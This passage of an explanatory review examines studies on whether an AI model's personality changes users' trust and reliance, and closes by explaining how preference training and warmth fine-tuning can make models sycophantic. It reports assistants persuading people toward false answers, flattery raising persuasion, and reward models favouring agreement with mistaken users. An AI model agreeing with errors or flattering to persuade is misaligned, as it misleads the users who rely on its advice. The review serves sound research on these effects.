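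The charity has ten people. With five opinions on the list, the threshold is 10 / 5 = 2, so the two helpline workers are covered if they agree with each other. The bookkeeper, who alone wants a trial first, would be sure of a place only on a list of ten. If the group asks for a single statement, the threshold is all ten people, so the rule protects only a view that everyone shares.

The guarantee sets only a minimum. In a list of seven opinions, two very popular ones might be enough to satisfy it, and the other five could repeat them. Longer lists also take more time to read, and people ask for a synthesis to save that time.

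For a group as small as the charity, a few sentences would be enough: "Seven of the ten would switch to a four-day week now. The two helpline workers object because of Friday callers, and the bookkeeper wants a trial first. Nobody has said how many people call on a Friday." The director can see from the last sentence what she needs to find out before she decides.

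## Does an assistant's personality change how much people say they trust it?

An assistant's manner could affect how much people trust it even when its job stays the same. Researchers have tested this by giving people different versions of an assistant, then asking how much they trusted it. People usually notice the differences and like some versions much more than others, but the effect on stated trust is smaller and less consistent.

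### How strongly a personality shows

In *Vibe Check*, Desai and Rahman asked 150 adults in the United States to plan a day trip to New York with an assistant based on GPT-4o. They set all its Big Five personality traits to low, medium or high, and 50 people used each version. Users had up to ten minutes to choose a neighbourhood, activities and transport, and to get a timetable for the day.

| Average rating | Low | Medium | High |
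|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.30 | 5.79 | 5.52 |
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 4.93 | 5.67 | 5.43 |
| Intention to use it again (1–7) | 4.31 | 5.26 | 4.58 |
| Perceived intelligence (1–5) | 3.88 | 4.31 | 3.82 |

People trusted the medium version significantly more than the low one (p = 0.011 after correction for multiple comparisons). If we picked one user of each version at random, the one who used the medium version would report more trust about two times in three.

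Desai and Rahman describe the results as an inverted U, in which ratings rise as the personality gets stronger and then fall. This holds for likeability and perceived intelligence, on which the medium version was rated higher than the high one. For trust, the difference between those two versions could easily be chance (p = 0.379), so the experiment doesn't show that a strong personality reduces trust. Some users did find the high version off-putting, including one who compared it to "a teenage cheerleader" and thought it less credible as a result.

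The low setting should also make an assistant seem cold, anxious and careless, rather than lacking in personality, because it lowers agreeableness, emotional stability and conscientiousness. Any of these changes could have reduced trust, and the experiment can't show which did because all five traits changed together. It also didn't include GPT-4o with its ordinary personality, which Desai and Rahman found to be extremely agreeable and open. A medium personality might therefore earn either more or less trust than the assistant people already use.

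### Sharing a personality and sharing an opinion

If people are drawn to those who resemble them, the best personality for an assistant may depend on the user. Desai and Rahman measured the resemblance with an alignment score:

alignment = 1 − √(sum of the squared differences on the five traits) / √80

Each trait is scored from 1 to 5, so the largest possible difference is 4 on any one trait and √80 across all five. Suppose a user scores 4 for openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and 3 for extraversion and emotional stability. Her alignment is 0.81 with the medium version (all 3s), 0.63 with the high version (all 5s) and 0.34 with the low version (all 1s).

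People with higher alignment scores reported more trust, with a correlation of 0.29. But most people resembled the medium version more than the others, so the correlation partly repeats the finding that the medium version earned more trust than the low one. Once the researchers controlled for which version each person had used, alignment explained only another 2.5% of the variation in trust, a borderline result (p = 0.049).

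Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Bytes of a Feather*, ran a cleaner test with 1,000 people in the UK. Each person spent three to five minutes with an assistant based on GPT-5, discussing a question such as whether space exploration is worth the investment. The researchers chose at random whether the assistant was extraverted or introverted, and which side it argued. They had already measured each participant's extraversion and opinion on the question.

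People trusted an assistant more when it shared their opinion, but not when it shared their personality. In an analysis that included both, an increase of one standard deviation in shared opinion was associated with an increase of 0.218 standard deviations in trust, while the same increase in shared personality was associated with a slight decrease of 0.069. Supporters of a proposal had more trust in the assistant that argued for it, and opponents had more trust in the one that argued against it. The researchers had picked the assistant's stance at random, so users could not judge its reliability by whether it agreed with them.

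Extraversion by itself made no significant difference to trust, which averaged 3.42 out of 5 for the extraverted assistant and 3.37 for the introverted one. Participants did notice the change in manner, since they rated the extraverted assistant as warmer (3.42 compared with 3.03) and exchanged more messages with it.

Introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extraverts did, which is the opposite of similarity attraction. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts found it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved assistant. This seems plausible for a task that requires at least three minutes of discussion, but it may not apply to someone who wants a quick answer.

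How much people said they trusted the assistant was also a poor indicator of how much it influenced them. They trusted it more and rated it as more persuasive when it agreed with them, but their opinions moved further towards its position when it disagreed. This may be partly because people who already agree with an assistant have less room to move towards its position.

### Agreeable and friendly assistants

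*The Differential Effects of Agreeableness and Extraversion on Older Adults' Perceptions* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) tested the two traits separately with 140 Americans whose average age was 66. Participants watched storyboards about Robin, a voice assistant in the home of an older man called Arthur. Robin reminded Arthur about chores or warned him of an emergency, then explained why it had spoken.

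GPT-5 wrote the explanations, and the same neutral synthetic voice read them all. Robin was high or low in either agreeableness or extraversion, and 35 people saw each of the four versions. On bin day, the agreeable Robin said that "now might be a helpful time to nudge you". The disagreeable Robin brought up a time when Arthur skipped bin day and the rubbish piled up.

Participants found the agreeable Robin more empathetic than the disagreeable one, which they liked least of the four versions. One participant complained about its "little digs". Trust did not differ significantly among the versions (p = 0.151). The agreeable Robin scored higher on trust than the disagreeable one, but the difference was significant only before correction for multiple comparisons. With 35 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Extraversion had no significant overall effect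 on trust or any other rating.

Participants also trusted Robin more when it cited sensors in the home than when it cited earlier conversations with Arthur (p = 0.006). The advantage appeared mainly in emergencies and was largest for the introverted Robin. Each participant rated both kinds of explanation but only one personality, which made an effect of evidence easier to detect than an effect of personality. The result therefore doesn't show that evidence matters more than personality.

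The more agreeable participants were, the less they trusted the disagreeable Robin (a correlation of −0.36). Participants' own extraversion made no significant difference to their trust in any version. The extraversion result is consistent with Eder and colleagues' explanation, since people watching a storyboard don't have to keep a conversation going. But it is only weak support, because correlations in groups of 35 are imprecise.

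Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, studied friendly language with 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two chats, written by GPT-4.5, in which a student complained that classmates had ignored their ideas. In the relational chat, the assistant talked like a friend ("I've got your back no matter what happens"). In the transparent chat, it mentioned that AI has no feelings and described what students generally experience. In both chats, the assistant encouraged the student to talk to the group.

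| Adolescents' average rating (1–5) | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Humanlike qualities | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |

Trust had the smallest gap of the five measures. Style accounted for about 2% of the variation in trust, after adjustment for other factors, compared with 25% for emotional closeness. The difference in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but trust was measured with a single question. Kim and colleagues also do not list trust among the effects that held up when they controlled for the adolescents' AI use and mental health diagnoses.

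They conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not significant in their statistical model (p = 0.082). That conclusion is doubtful, since the raw gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust. If the relational assistant did seem more helpful, that could explain some of the extra trust. The transparent assistant also stated that AI has no feelings, so the experiment can't show whether friendly language raised trust or the disclaimer lowered it.

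Among those who expressed a view, 67% of adolescents preferred the relational style and 14% the transparent one. For parents choosing for their child, the figures were 53% and 29%. Adolescents who preferred the relational style had, on average, worse family relationships and more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. The effect on trust could therefore be larger than average among the adolescents most drawn to a relational assistant, though the study did not report this comparison.

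*AI Personas in Highly Regulated Environments* (Vasiliu and Guarese, 2026) describes a test in which experienced operators at a pharmaceutical company followed spoken maintenance instructions. One persona spoke as a friendly expert colleague, and the other as the machine under repair. Participants called the colleague "supportive" and the machine "cold" or even "aggressive", but their trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two personas.

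Nearly all the operators also read out a supposedly secure password when the assistant asked for it. Vasiliu and Guarese suspect that people trusted the assistant partly because their employer had endorsed it. If most of the trust in a workplace assistant comes from the employer, changing the assistant's tone may have little effect.

### Humanlike design in six countries

Friendliness is one of several features that can make an assistant seem human. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested a wider set of these features with 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants chatted briefly in their own language with an assistant based on GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food.

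The researchers varied the assistant's presentation and sociability. The humanlike version had a human name and icon, informal language and an uneven response speed, while the plain version had a robot icon and steady, neutral replies. The sociable assistant showed empathy and asked personal follow-up questions, while the less sociable one kept to facts and the task.

People rated the most humanlike version as 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the plainest one, and they sent it more messages, but they did not report significantly more trust in it. Each person also played a trust game, starting with 100 points worth real money and sending as many as they liked to the assistant. The points they sent tripled, and the assistant chose how many to return.

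final points = (100 − x) + y

People who expect the assistant to share should send it more. They sent almost the same amount to the most humanlike version as to the plainest one, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. A further test ruled out an average difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations, which is better evidence of little or no effect than a non-significant result from a small study.

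However, the game measures an unusual kind of trust. The researchers told participants that the assistant was trying to maximise its own points, so a person could sensibly keep her points and still trust its recipes.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust failed to rise because the humanlike versions seemed no more competent or intelligent. This fits Lee and See's account, in which a machine's performance is one of the main grounds for trusting it.

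The average also hides some differences between countries. Humanlike design raised self-reported trust in Brazil. In Japan, trust fell when the assistant had a humanlike presentation but a factual manner. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice inauthentic friendliness, though they did not test this.

The researchers conclude that the effects of humanlike design depend on culture. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. About 100 people used each version in each country, which was enough to detect only fairly large effects. The researchers compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, making 108 comparisons. Even if the design had no effect, about five of these would reach the usual threshold by chance. The Brazilian results point the same way on several measures, which makes chance a less likely explanation,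 but those measures all came from the same people. The researchers call the country results exploratory.

### Why higher trust after use can mislead

In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let 60 people adjust the personality of a GPT-4.1 chatbot using eight sliders for traits such as decency, vibrancy and neuroticism. Participants talked to it about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project, and could move one slider after each exchange.

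Participants rated their trust in automation in general at an average of 3.57 out of 5 before the session, and their trust in the chatbot at 3.85 afterwards. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001), and Jayasiriwardene and colleagues conclude that using the system increased trust.

The comparison doesn't show this, because participants rated automation in general the first time and the chatbot the second. Someone might give dentists in general 3.5 out of 5 before an appointment and her own dentist 4 out of 5 after it, without having changed her mind about either. Many participants might likewise have rated a chatbot above automation in general before they saw the sliders. The researchers also changed the wording of the first questionnaire slightly, so the questions did not match exactly.

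Even if the study had asked about the same chatbot both times, it could not have isolated the effect of the sliders, because every participant had them. Trust could also have risen because the chatbot gave good answers, because people got used to it, or because they felt polite towards something they had just been talking to. A quarter of participants said that moving the sliders had little impact on the replies.

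A better experiment would randomly give some people a chatbot with sliders and others the same chatbot without them, then ask both groups the same questions about it. A third group could use a chatbot fixed to the settings that someone in the first group had chosen. If people trusted the chatbot more when they chose the settings themselves, the reason would have to be either the feeling of control or a better fit with their own tastes.

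### Which effects are likely to hold up

Agreeableness and friendly language have the most consistent effects, but mainly on how much people like an assistant. Their effect on trust is probably small, and it may come more from avoiding coldness than from adding warmth. People liked the disagreeable version of Robin less than every other version, but they liked the agreeable version no more than the two that varied in extraversion. For designers who want people to trust an assistant, avoiding rudeness is probably more important than adding cheerfulness.

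An assistant's extraversion had no significant overall effect on trust in two experiments, one with a live debate and the other with storyboards. The larger experiment had 1,000 participants, so extraversion probably has little average effect in settings like these. The evidence for a medium-strength personality is weaker because it comes from one trip-planning task.

Shared opinion has the clearest effect on trust. The main evidence is a single experiment on five topics in one country, but Eder and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Mehrotra and colleagues that people trust an agent more when its values are similar to theirs. Developers could therefore win trust with a sycophantic assistant that agrees with every user, but this would be risky.

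The best evidence that the task matters comes from Robin, whose use of sensors raised trust mainly in emergencies. There is much less evidence about age. Mathur and colleagues had no younger group for comparison, and Kim and colleagues collected ratings from parents but analysed only the adolescents'. Younger adolescents trusted the relational assistant slightly more (age and trust correlated at −0.15), but this is too little to show that children and adults respond differently.

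These studies mostly measure first impressions. The chats in the trip-planning, debate and cross-national experiments lasted ten minutes or less, and no participant took the trip to New York or learned whether the assistant's arguments were sound. The storyboards and written chats are even further from ordinary use because participants judged how an assistant treated someone else. A reproachful reminder might become much more annoying after a month at home, or people might stop noticing it. The studies that named a model used OpenAI models no newer than GPT-5, so they don't show how people respond to the assistants of late 2026.

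In a longer experiment, researchers could give people a friendly or a plain assistant for several weeks, have both make the same mistakes, and ask about trust after each one. If trust fell more slowly for the friendly version, its manner would be reducing the effect of mistakes on trust. A single rating after a pleasant ten-minute chat can't measure that effect.

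## Does an assistant's personality change how far people follow its advice?

Few experiments have varied an assistant's persona and measured whether people accept an answer, change a decision or open a source. In these experiments, people often followed the assistant regardless of its manner, and personality had small or uncertain effects.

### An assistant that argued against the experts

In their experiment on a fictional flood barrier, Yazan and colleagues told 407 people in the UK that experts had listed the project's risks and recommended setting aside money to cover them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they approved this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again.

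The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It never told anyone to reject the budget, but each answer ended by encouraging the participant to reconsider it. The researchers varied whether the assistant showed warmth, through praise and emojis, and whether it tailored its explanations to the participant. Tailored assistants explained the arguments with comparisons from the participant's job, studies or hobbies, while general ones gave the same arguments without the comparisons.

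| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Initial approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, general | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, general | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

The plainest assistant did the most damage to confidence in the experts. Adding warmth alone reduced the fall by 7.5 points and adding tailoring alone reduced it by 7.1, but adding both reduced it by much less. This is an interaction, which means that the effect of one cue depends on whether the other is present. If the two reductions had simply added up, the result for the warm, tailored assistant would have been:

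11.5 − 7.5 − 7.1 = −3.1

Confidence in the experts would then have risen by about 3 points. Instead it fell by 8.2, so the interaction was about 11 points (p = 0.017). The warm, tailored assistant was still slightly less persuasive than the plainest one, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.285).

Tailoring answers made only the neutral assistant less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's background suit a warm assistant and seem out of place from a neutral one, but they didn't ask participants about this. The extra length of tailored answers, about 21 words, may have diluted the arguments, but it can't explain the difference because it was the same for warm and neutral answers.

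Many people changed their decision after the chat, and the amount of change was similar with all four assistants. Of the people who first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the chat, while only 9.5% of those who first rejected it then approved it. The experiment had no group that reconsidered without a chat, so it doesn't show how much of the change the assistants caused. It also doesn't show over-reliance, because the budget question had no right answer.

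### What trust did and did not explain

Warmth might work by raising trust, which then makes people easier to persuade. Researchers test for such a route with a mediation analysis, which multiplies the estimated effect of the cue on trust by the association between trust and the outcome. Yazan and colleagues measured two kinds of trust. Competent trust was the belief that the assistant was honest and unbiased, and emotional trust was feeling comfortable about relying on it. For warmth and competent trust, in standardised units, the calculation is:

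−0.025 × 0.196 ≈ −0.005

Warmth's effect through trust was practically zero, mainly because warmth barely changed trust. The results for emotional trust and for tailoring were also close to zero, so the analysis gives no evidence that warmth or tailoring worked through trust.

Trust was still related to influence. People with more competent trust lost more confidence in the experts and were more likely to reject the budget. Among people with the same level of competent trust, those with more emotional trust lost less confidence in the experts. However, participants rated their trust after making their decisions, so siding with the assistant might have led them to rate it as more honest.

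People who said they knew a lot about AI trusted the assistant's competence less than other people did, but they were more likely to switch to its side. Perhaps they were confident that they could judge its arguments for themselves.

### An undetected effect may still exist

The flood-barrier experiment leaves open whether an assistant's warmth affects decisions. Among the initial approvers, 80 of the 140 with a neutral assistant switched, as did 86 of the 151 with a warm one (57% in both cases). A 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these counts, runs from about −12 to +11 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with a warm assistant persuading 11 more people in every 100, which would matter a great deal in a product with millions of users.

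A yes-or-no decision is also a less sensitive measure than a rating, because someone can lose ten points of confidence in the experts and still approve their budget.

The significant results for confidence should also be treated with some caution. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a standardised effect of 0.20 for either cue alone and 0.24 for the interaction. It found smaller effects, of about 0.15 and 0.20 respectively. When a study is too small to detect an effect reliably, statistically significant estimates tend to be too large, so the real interaction is probably weaker than 11 points.

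### Warmth when the answer is wrong

The same three researchers found some evidence that warmth affects choices in a task with right answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A warm or neutral chatbot based on GPT-4.1 suggested an answer to each, and three of its six suggestions were wrong. Participants could also search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

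When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one (p = 0.030). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

In the study by Yazan and colleagues, warmth seems to have made people agree with the chatbot somewhat more often in general, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that warmth amplifies over-reliance, but it raised the odds of choosing the chatbot's right answers nearly as much as the odds of choosing its wrong ones. The increase for right answers was about 1.9 times and only just missed significance (p = 0.057). Warmth also didn't detectably lower accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. People could choose its wrong answers more often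 without scoring lower because each question had four options, so those who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick another wrong one.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 opened none. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect in either direction.

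People who opened more web pages to check answers were no more accurate, but those who consulted other AI tools were more accurate. The researchers had taken the wrong options from misleading search results, so this task was unusually hard for people who searched the web.

### Can a persona encourage people to check?

In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) tried to use an assistant's persona to influence whether people checked its sources. They expected a scientific manner to sound so authoritative that people would see less need to check.

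In one study, 57 people each received one of two prepared conversations about coffee and heart health. The Friendly persona used emojis and humour, and mentioned that filtered coffee is "tastier too". The Scientific persona used statistics and words like "atherogenic". Both made the same claims, one of which was false. Each of the persona's three answers included links to two pages of accurate information. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions.

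Two-thirds of participants clicked no links. Participants who used the Friendly persona loaded source pages more often (p = 0.007), but the number of different links they clicked was not significantly higher.

The pattern also depended on health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. People with high health literacy clicked more with the Friendly persona, as Degachi and colleagues had predicted, but those with low health literacy clicked more with the Scientific one. Degachi and colleagues suggest that the second group may have struggled to understand the scientific answers and gone to the sources for help. Some participants did say they found the Scientific persona hard to follow.

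These results are fragile. Four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each, accounting for at least 40% of all visits. The statistical method, Poisson regression, assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their predicted mean. The variance of the visits was about 16 times their mean, so the p-values are probably too small. The regression also used 17 predictors for 57 people, only 17 of whom had low health literacy. The reversal is worth testing in a larger study, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to guide the design of assistants.

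The persona made no detectable difference to reliance, accuracy, trust or satisfaction. With three questions per person, the study could have detected only a large effect on reliance or accuracy. Agreement was also a noisy measure. For example, one participant read the chatbot's false claim that the risk starts above 600 mg of caffeine, reasoned that 500 mg was close enough, and reached the right answer by accident.

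Degachi and colleagues propose an assistant that adapts its persona to its own confidence. For people with low health literacy, it would be warm and informal when confident, and colder and more scientific when unsure. But this encourages checking by making answers harder to understand, and some readers might give up instead. It could also backfire with people with high health literacy, who seemed to check the Scientific persona less.

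It seems better for an assistant to state its doubt plainly. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which people agreed with a search assistant's answers less often when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. Degachi and colleagues suggest showing a preview of a source when the user hovers over its link. This would help people who don't want to leave the conversation, though links can reassure people who never open them. One participant was satisfied because the assistant "also pasted source links, however, I did not double check it".

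### Does experience correct reliance?

If a persona made people rely too much on an assistant, they might learn to rely on it less as they watched it make mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn this, though they did not vary the persona.

Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

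The table shows how many people changed to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback? | Right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
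| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

People who received feedback relied less on an assistant that had been wrong. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed. The third experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning 420 people to receive feedback or not, and the result was the same. The 10-point gap in its no-feedback row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.351).

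The 61% in the first experiment overstates the assistant's influence, because participants had been unsure about the fifth question and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The third experiment was a harder test. People had answered its fifth question correctly with about 95% confidence, so only about 3% should have switched by chance. Even so, without feedback, 48% of people gave up a right answer on the advice of the assistant that had always been wrong.

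People resisted false claims more often than true ones. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, which had no feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But resisting a false claim didn't make people warier of the assistant the next time. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

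The fourth experiment suggests that an assistant doesn't need time to persuade people. In the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. People relied heavily on GPT-5 from the start, and the main effect of feedback was to reduce that reliance when the assistant had made mistakes.

Jones and colleagues also looked for tactics associated with persuasion. When the adviser's first message included flattery, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high, after controlling for features of the participant's opening message. This doesn't show that flattery caused the persuasion, since the model may have flattered people who already seemed open to its view. Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned a warm style that included praise, and this style made the assistant less persuasive when used without tailoring. Their evidence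 is stronger because of the random assignment, but praising every question with a stock phrase may not have the same effect as complimenting someone's reasoning.

These experiments may overstate how badly people learn in everyday use. The participants in the first three were undergraduates who earned nothing extra for right answers, and all of them had only five short conversations with the adviser. The assistant was also trying to persuade them of false answers, whereas most of an ordinary assistant's errors are unintended. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are no longer current models, but newer ones may not be easier to resist.

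### Distrusted but followed, useful but distrusted

In the first of these experiments, 61% of people followed the advice of an assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations. Yet when people were then asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life, they rated it only 2.5 out of 7. Jones and colleagues treat this as a gap between trust and reliance. This is probably partly right, but people gave the rating after the last round of feedback, so some may have lost trust only after following the advice.

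The second experiment avoids this problem because nobody received feedback. Participants followed both assistants equally, even though they noticed that one was wrong less often. They rated the frequency of errors at 3.0 out of 7 for the assistant with the perfect record and 4.0 for the one that had always been wrong.

People can also distrust an assistant that helps them. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making but Reduces Trust* (2025) describes randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with assistants based on GPT-4o, now an old model. Some assistants had a political slant and others were neutral. People performed better and showed less bias with a partisan assistant, especially one whose politics opposed their own, but they underestimated how much it helped and overestimated how much the neutral one did.

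The proposed explanation is that people may stop thinking when they use a neutral assistant but stay engaged with a slanted one. A reader who disagrees with an assistant's politics has a reason to check its claims and look for what it has left out. Like a devil's advocate, the assistant can then improve her judgement even if she rejects its conclusion.

This doesn't make a single partisan assistant a safe default, because the benefit was greatest when people encountered opposing views, and people who choose their own assistant may well pick one that shares their politics. Pairing two assistants with biases on either side of the user's own view closed the gap between how well people performed and how much they valued the help. This result is some of the better evidence for showing users more than one viewpoint, at least on political questions.

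### When a trust score is the target

People who rate their satisfaction with an assistant or their trust in it often don't know whether its advice was any good. This is a problem for companies that use these ratings to choose between personas, which is a natural choice because the ratings are cheap to collect. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, people rated the reliability of the assistant with the perfect record at 4.5 out of 7 and the one that had always been wrong at 3.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most users of a real product also rarely find out quickly whether its advice was right, so its trust score could stay high while its advice got worse.

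Ratings can also favour the worse of two designs. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted financial adviser more even though its advice was worse. A company that chose personas by trust score would have released that adviser and rejected the partisan assistants. It might also have dropped the devil's advocate whose groups made the most accurate decisions, because those groups rated their own performance lowest.

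A designer could learn more by measuring over-reliance and under-reliance for each persona, using questions with known answers and some deliberately wrong advice. In a hypothetical example, a warmer tone leads people to accept 10 more of every 100 pieces of advice on yes-or-no decisions, whether or not the advice is right.

| Share of advice that is right | Extra right decisions | Extra wrong decisions | Net change per 100 decisions |
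|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1 | +8 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 4 | 6 | −2 |

The trust score might rise by the same amount in all three cases. The calculation also counts every error as equally serious, but in medicine or finance one extra wrong decision could outweigh nine extra right ones. A company would need to run the test separately for each kind of question, because an assistant that is right 90% of the time overall may do much worse on drug doses.

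Designers can also give users some of the feedback that made a difference in Jones and colleagues' experiments. An assistant that forecasts sales or estimates how long a job will take could show its earlier predictions next to the actual results. This is much harder for advice about careers or relationships, because the outcome comes late and has many causes, and users may have little besides the assistant's pleasant manner to judge the advice by.

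## Why do warm personas become sycophantic?

Users often can't tell whether an assistant's advice is right, so they judge it partly by the assistant's manner. The people whose ratings help to train models have the same difficulty. If they reward pleasant answers, training can make a model more pleasing but less accurate. Developers can also cause this problem more directly by training a model to sound warm.

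### How ratings can reward agreement

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback as part of post-training. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices by scoring answers. Training then makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour.

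Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a model more sycophantic. In the standard version, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other:

score of A − score of B = ln(probability that raters prefer A / probability that they prefer B)

Suppose users say that antibiotics cure colds, which is false, and raters prefer an answer that agrees 60% of the time. The odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the agreeing answer scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41, more than the correction. Before this training, the assistant agreed 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. If all agreeing answers score the same and all corrections score the same, the effect of training is:

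new odds of agreeing = old odds × 1.5^β

Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If raters preferred the correction 60% of the time instead, 1.5 would become 1 / 1.5.

| Strength of training (β) | How often the model agrees if raters lean towards agreement | How often it agrees if raters lean towards correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 2 | 36% | 10% |
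| 5 | 65% | 3% |

A mild preference for agreement among raters can therefore become a strong tendency in the model. But if raters usually prefer the correction, training reduces agreement, even if they sometimes choose a pleasing wrong answer. The calculation also averages the logarithms of the odds, so a few cases in which nearly all raters reject the agreeing answer can outweigh many in which a slight majority prefers it.

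Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, the models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest.

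A reward model can also learn to favour agreement even when its raters mostly dislike false agreement. In another invented example, raters compare 100 pairs of answers. The user is right in 80 pairs, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 72 of them. The user is wrong in the other 20, and raters choose the agreeing answer in only 8. Raters have still chosen agreement in 80 of the 100 pairs. A reward model that can't detect when users are wrong will learn that agreement is usually better and favour it even when the user is mistaken.

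Real ratings show part of this pattern. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to compare the answers in three large sets of human ratings. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Set of ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
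|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement was weak. In two of the three sets, it was stronger when users had their facts right than when they made an invalid moral claim, but in Chatbot Arena the reverse was true. This weakens the simple explanation that people like flattery and models learn it from them. However, the researchers did not test that explanation by training models on these ratings.

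Developers also use AI models as raters, and the wording of a persona can then affect how sycophantic the trained model becomes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 values, once with criteria that favoured the value and once with criteria that favoured its opposite. The average rate at which the model agreed when it should have objected was 39.9% in the first case and 36.9% in the second. Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 percentage points. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased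 sycophancy and others reduced it. Asking for a supportive persona can therefore teach a model to agree, but asking for some other trait may not.

### Five models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained models directly on warm answers, without using ratings. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 answers in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation. They told GPT-4o to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same, and compared a sample of 50 rewrites with the originals. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers: Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, all of which are now old.

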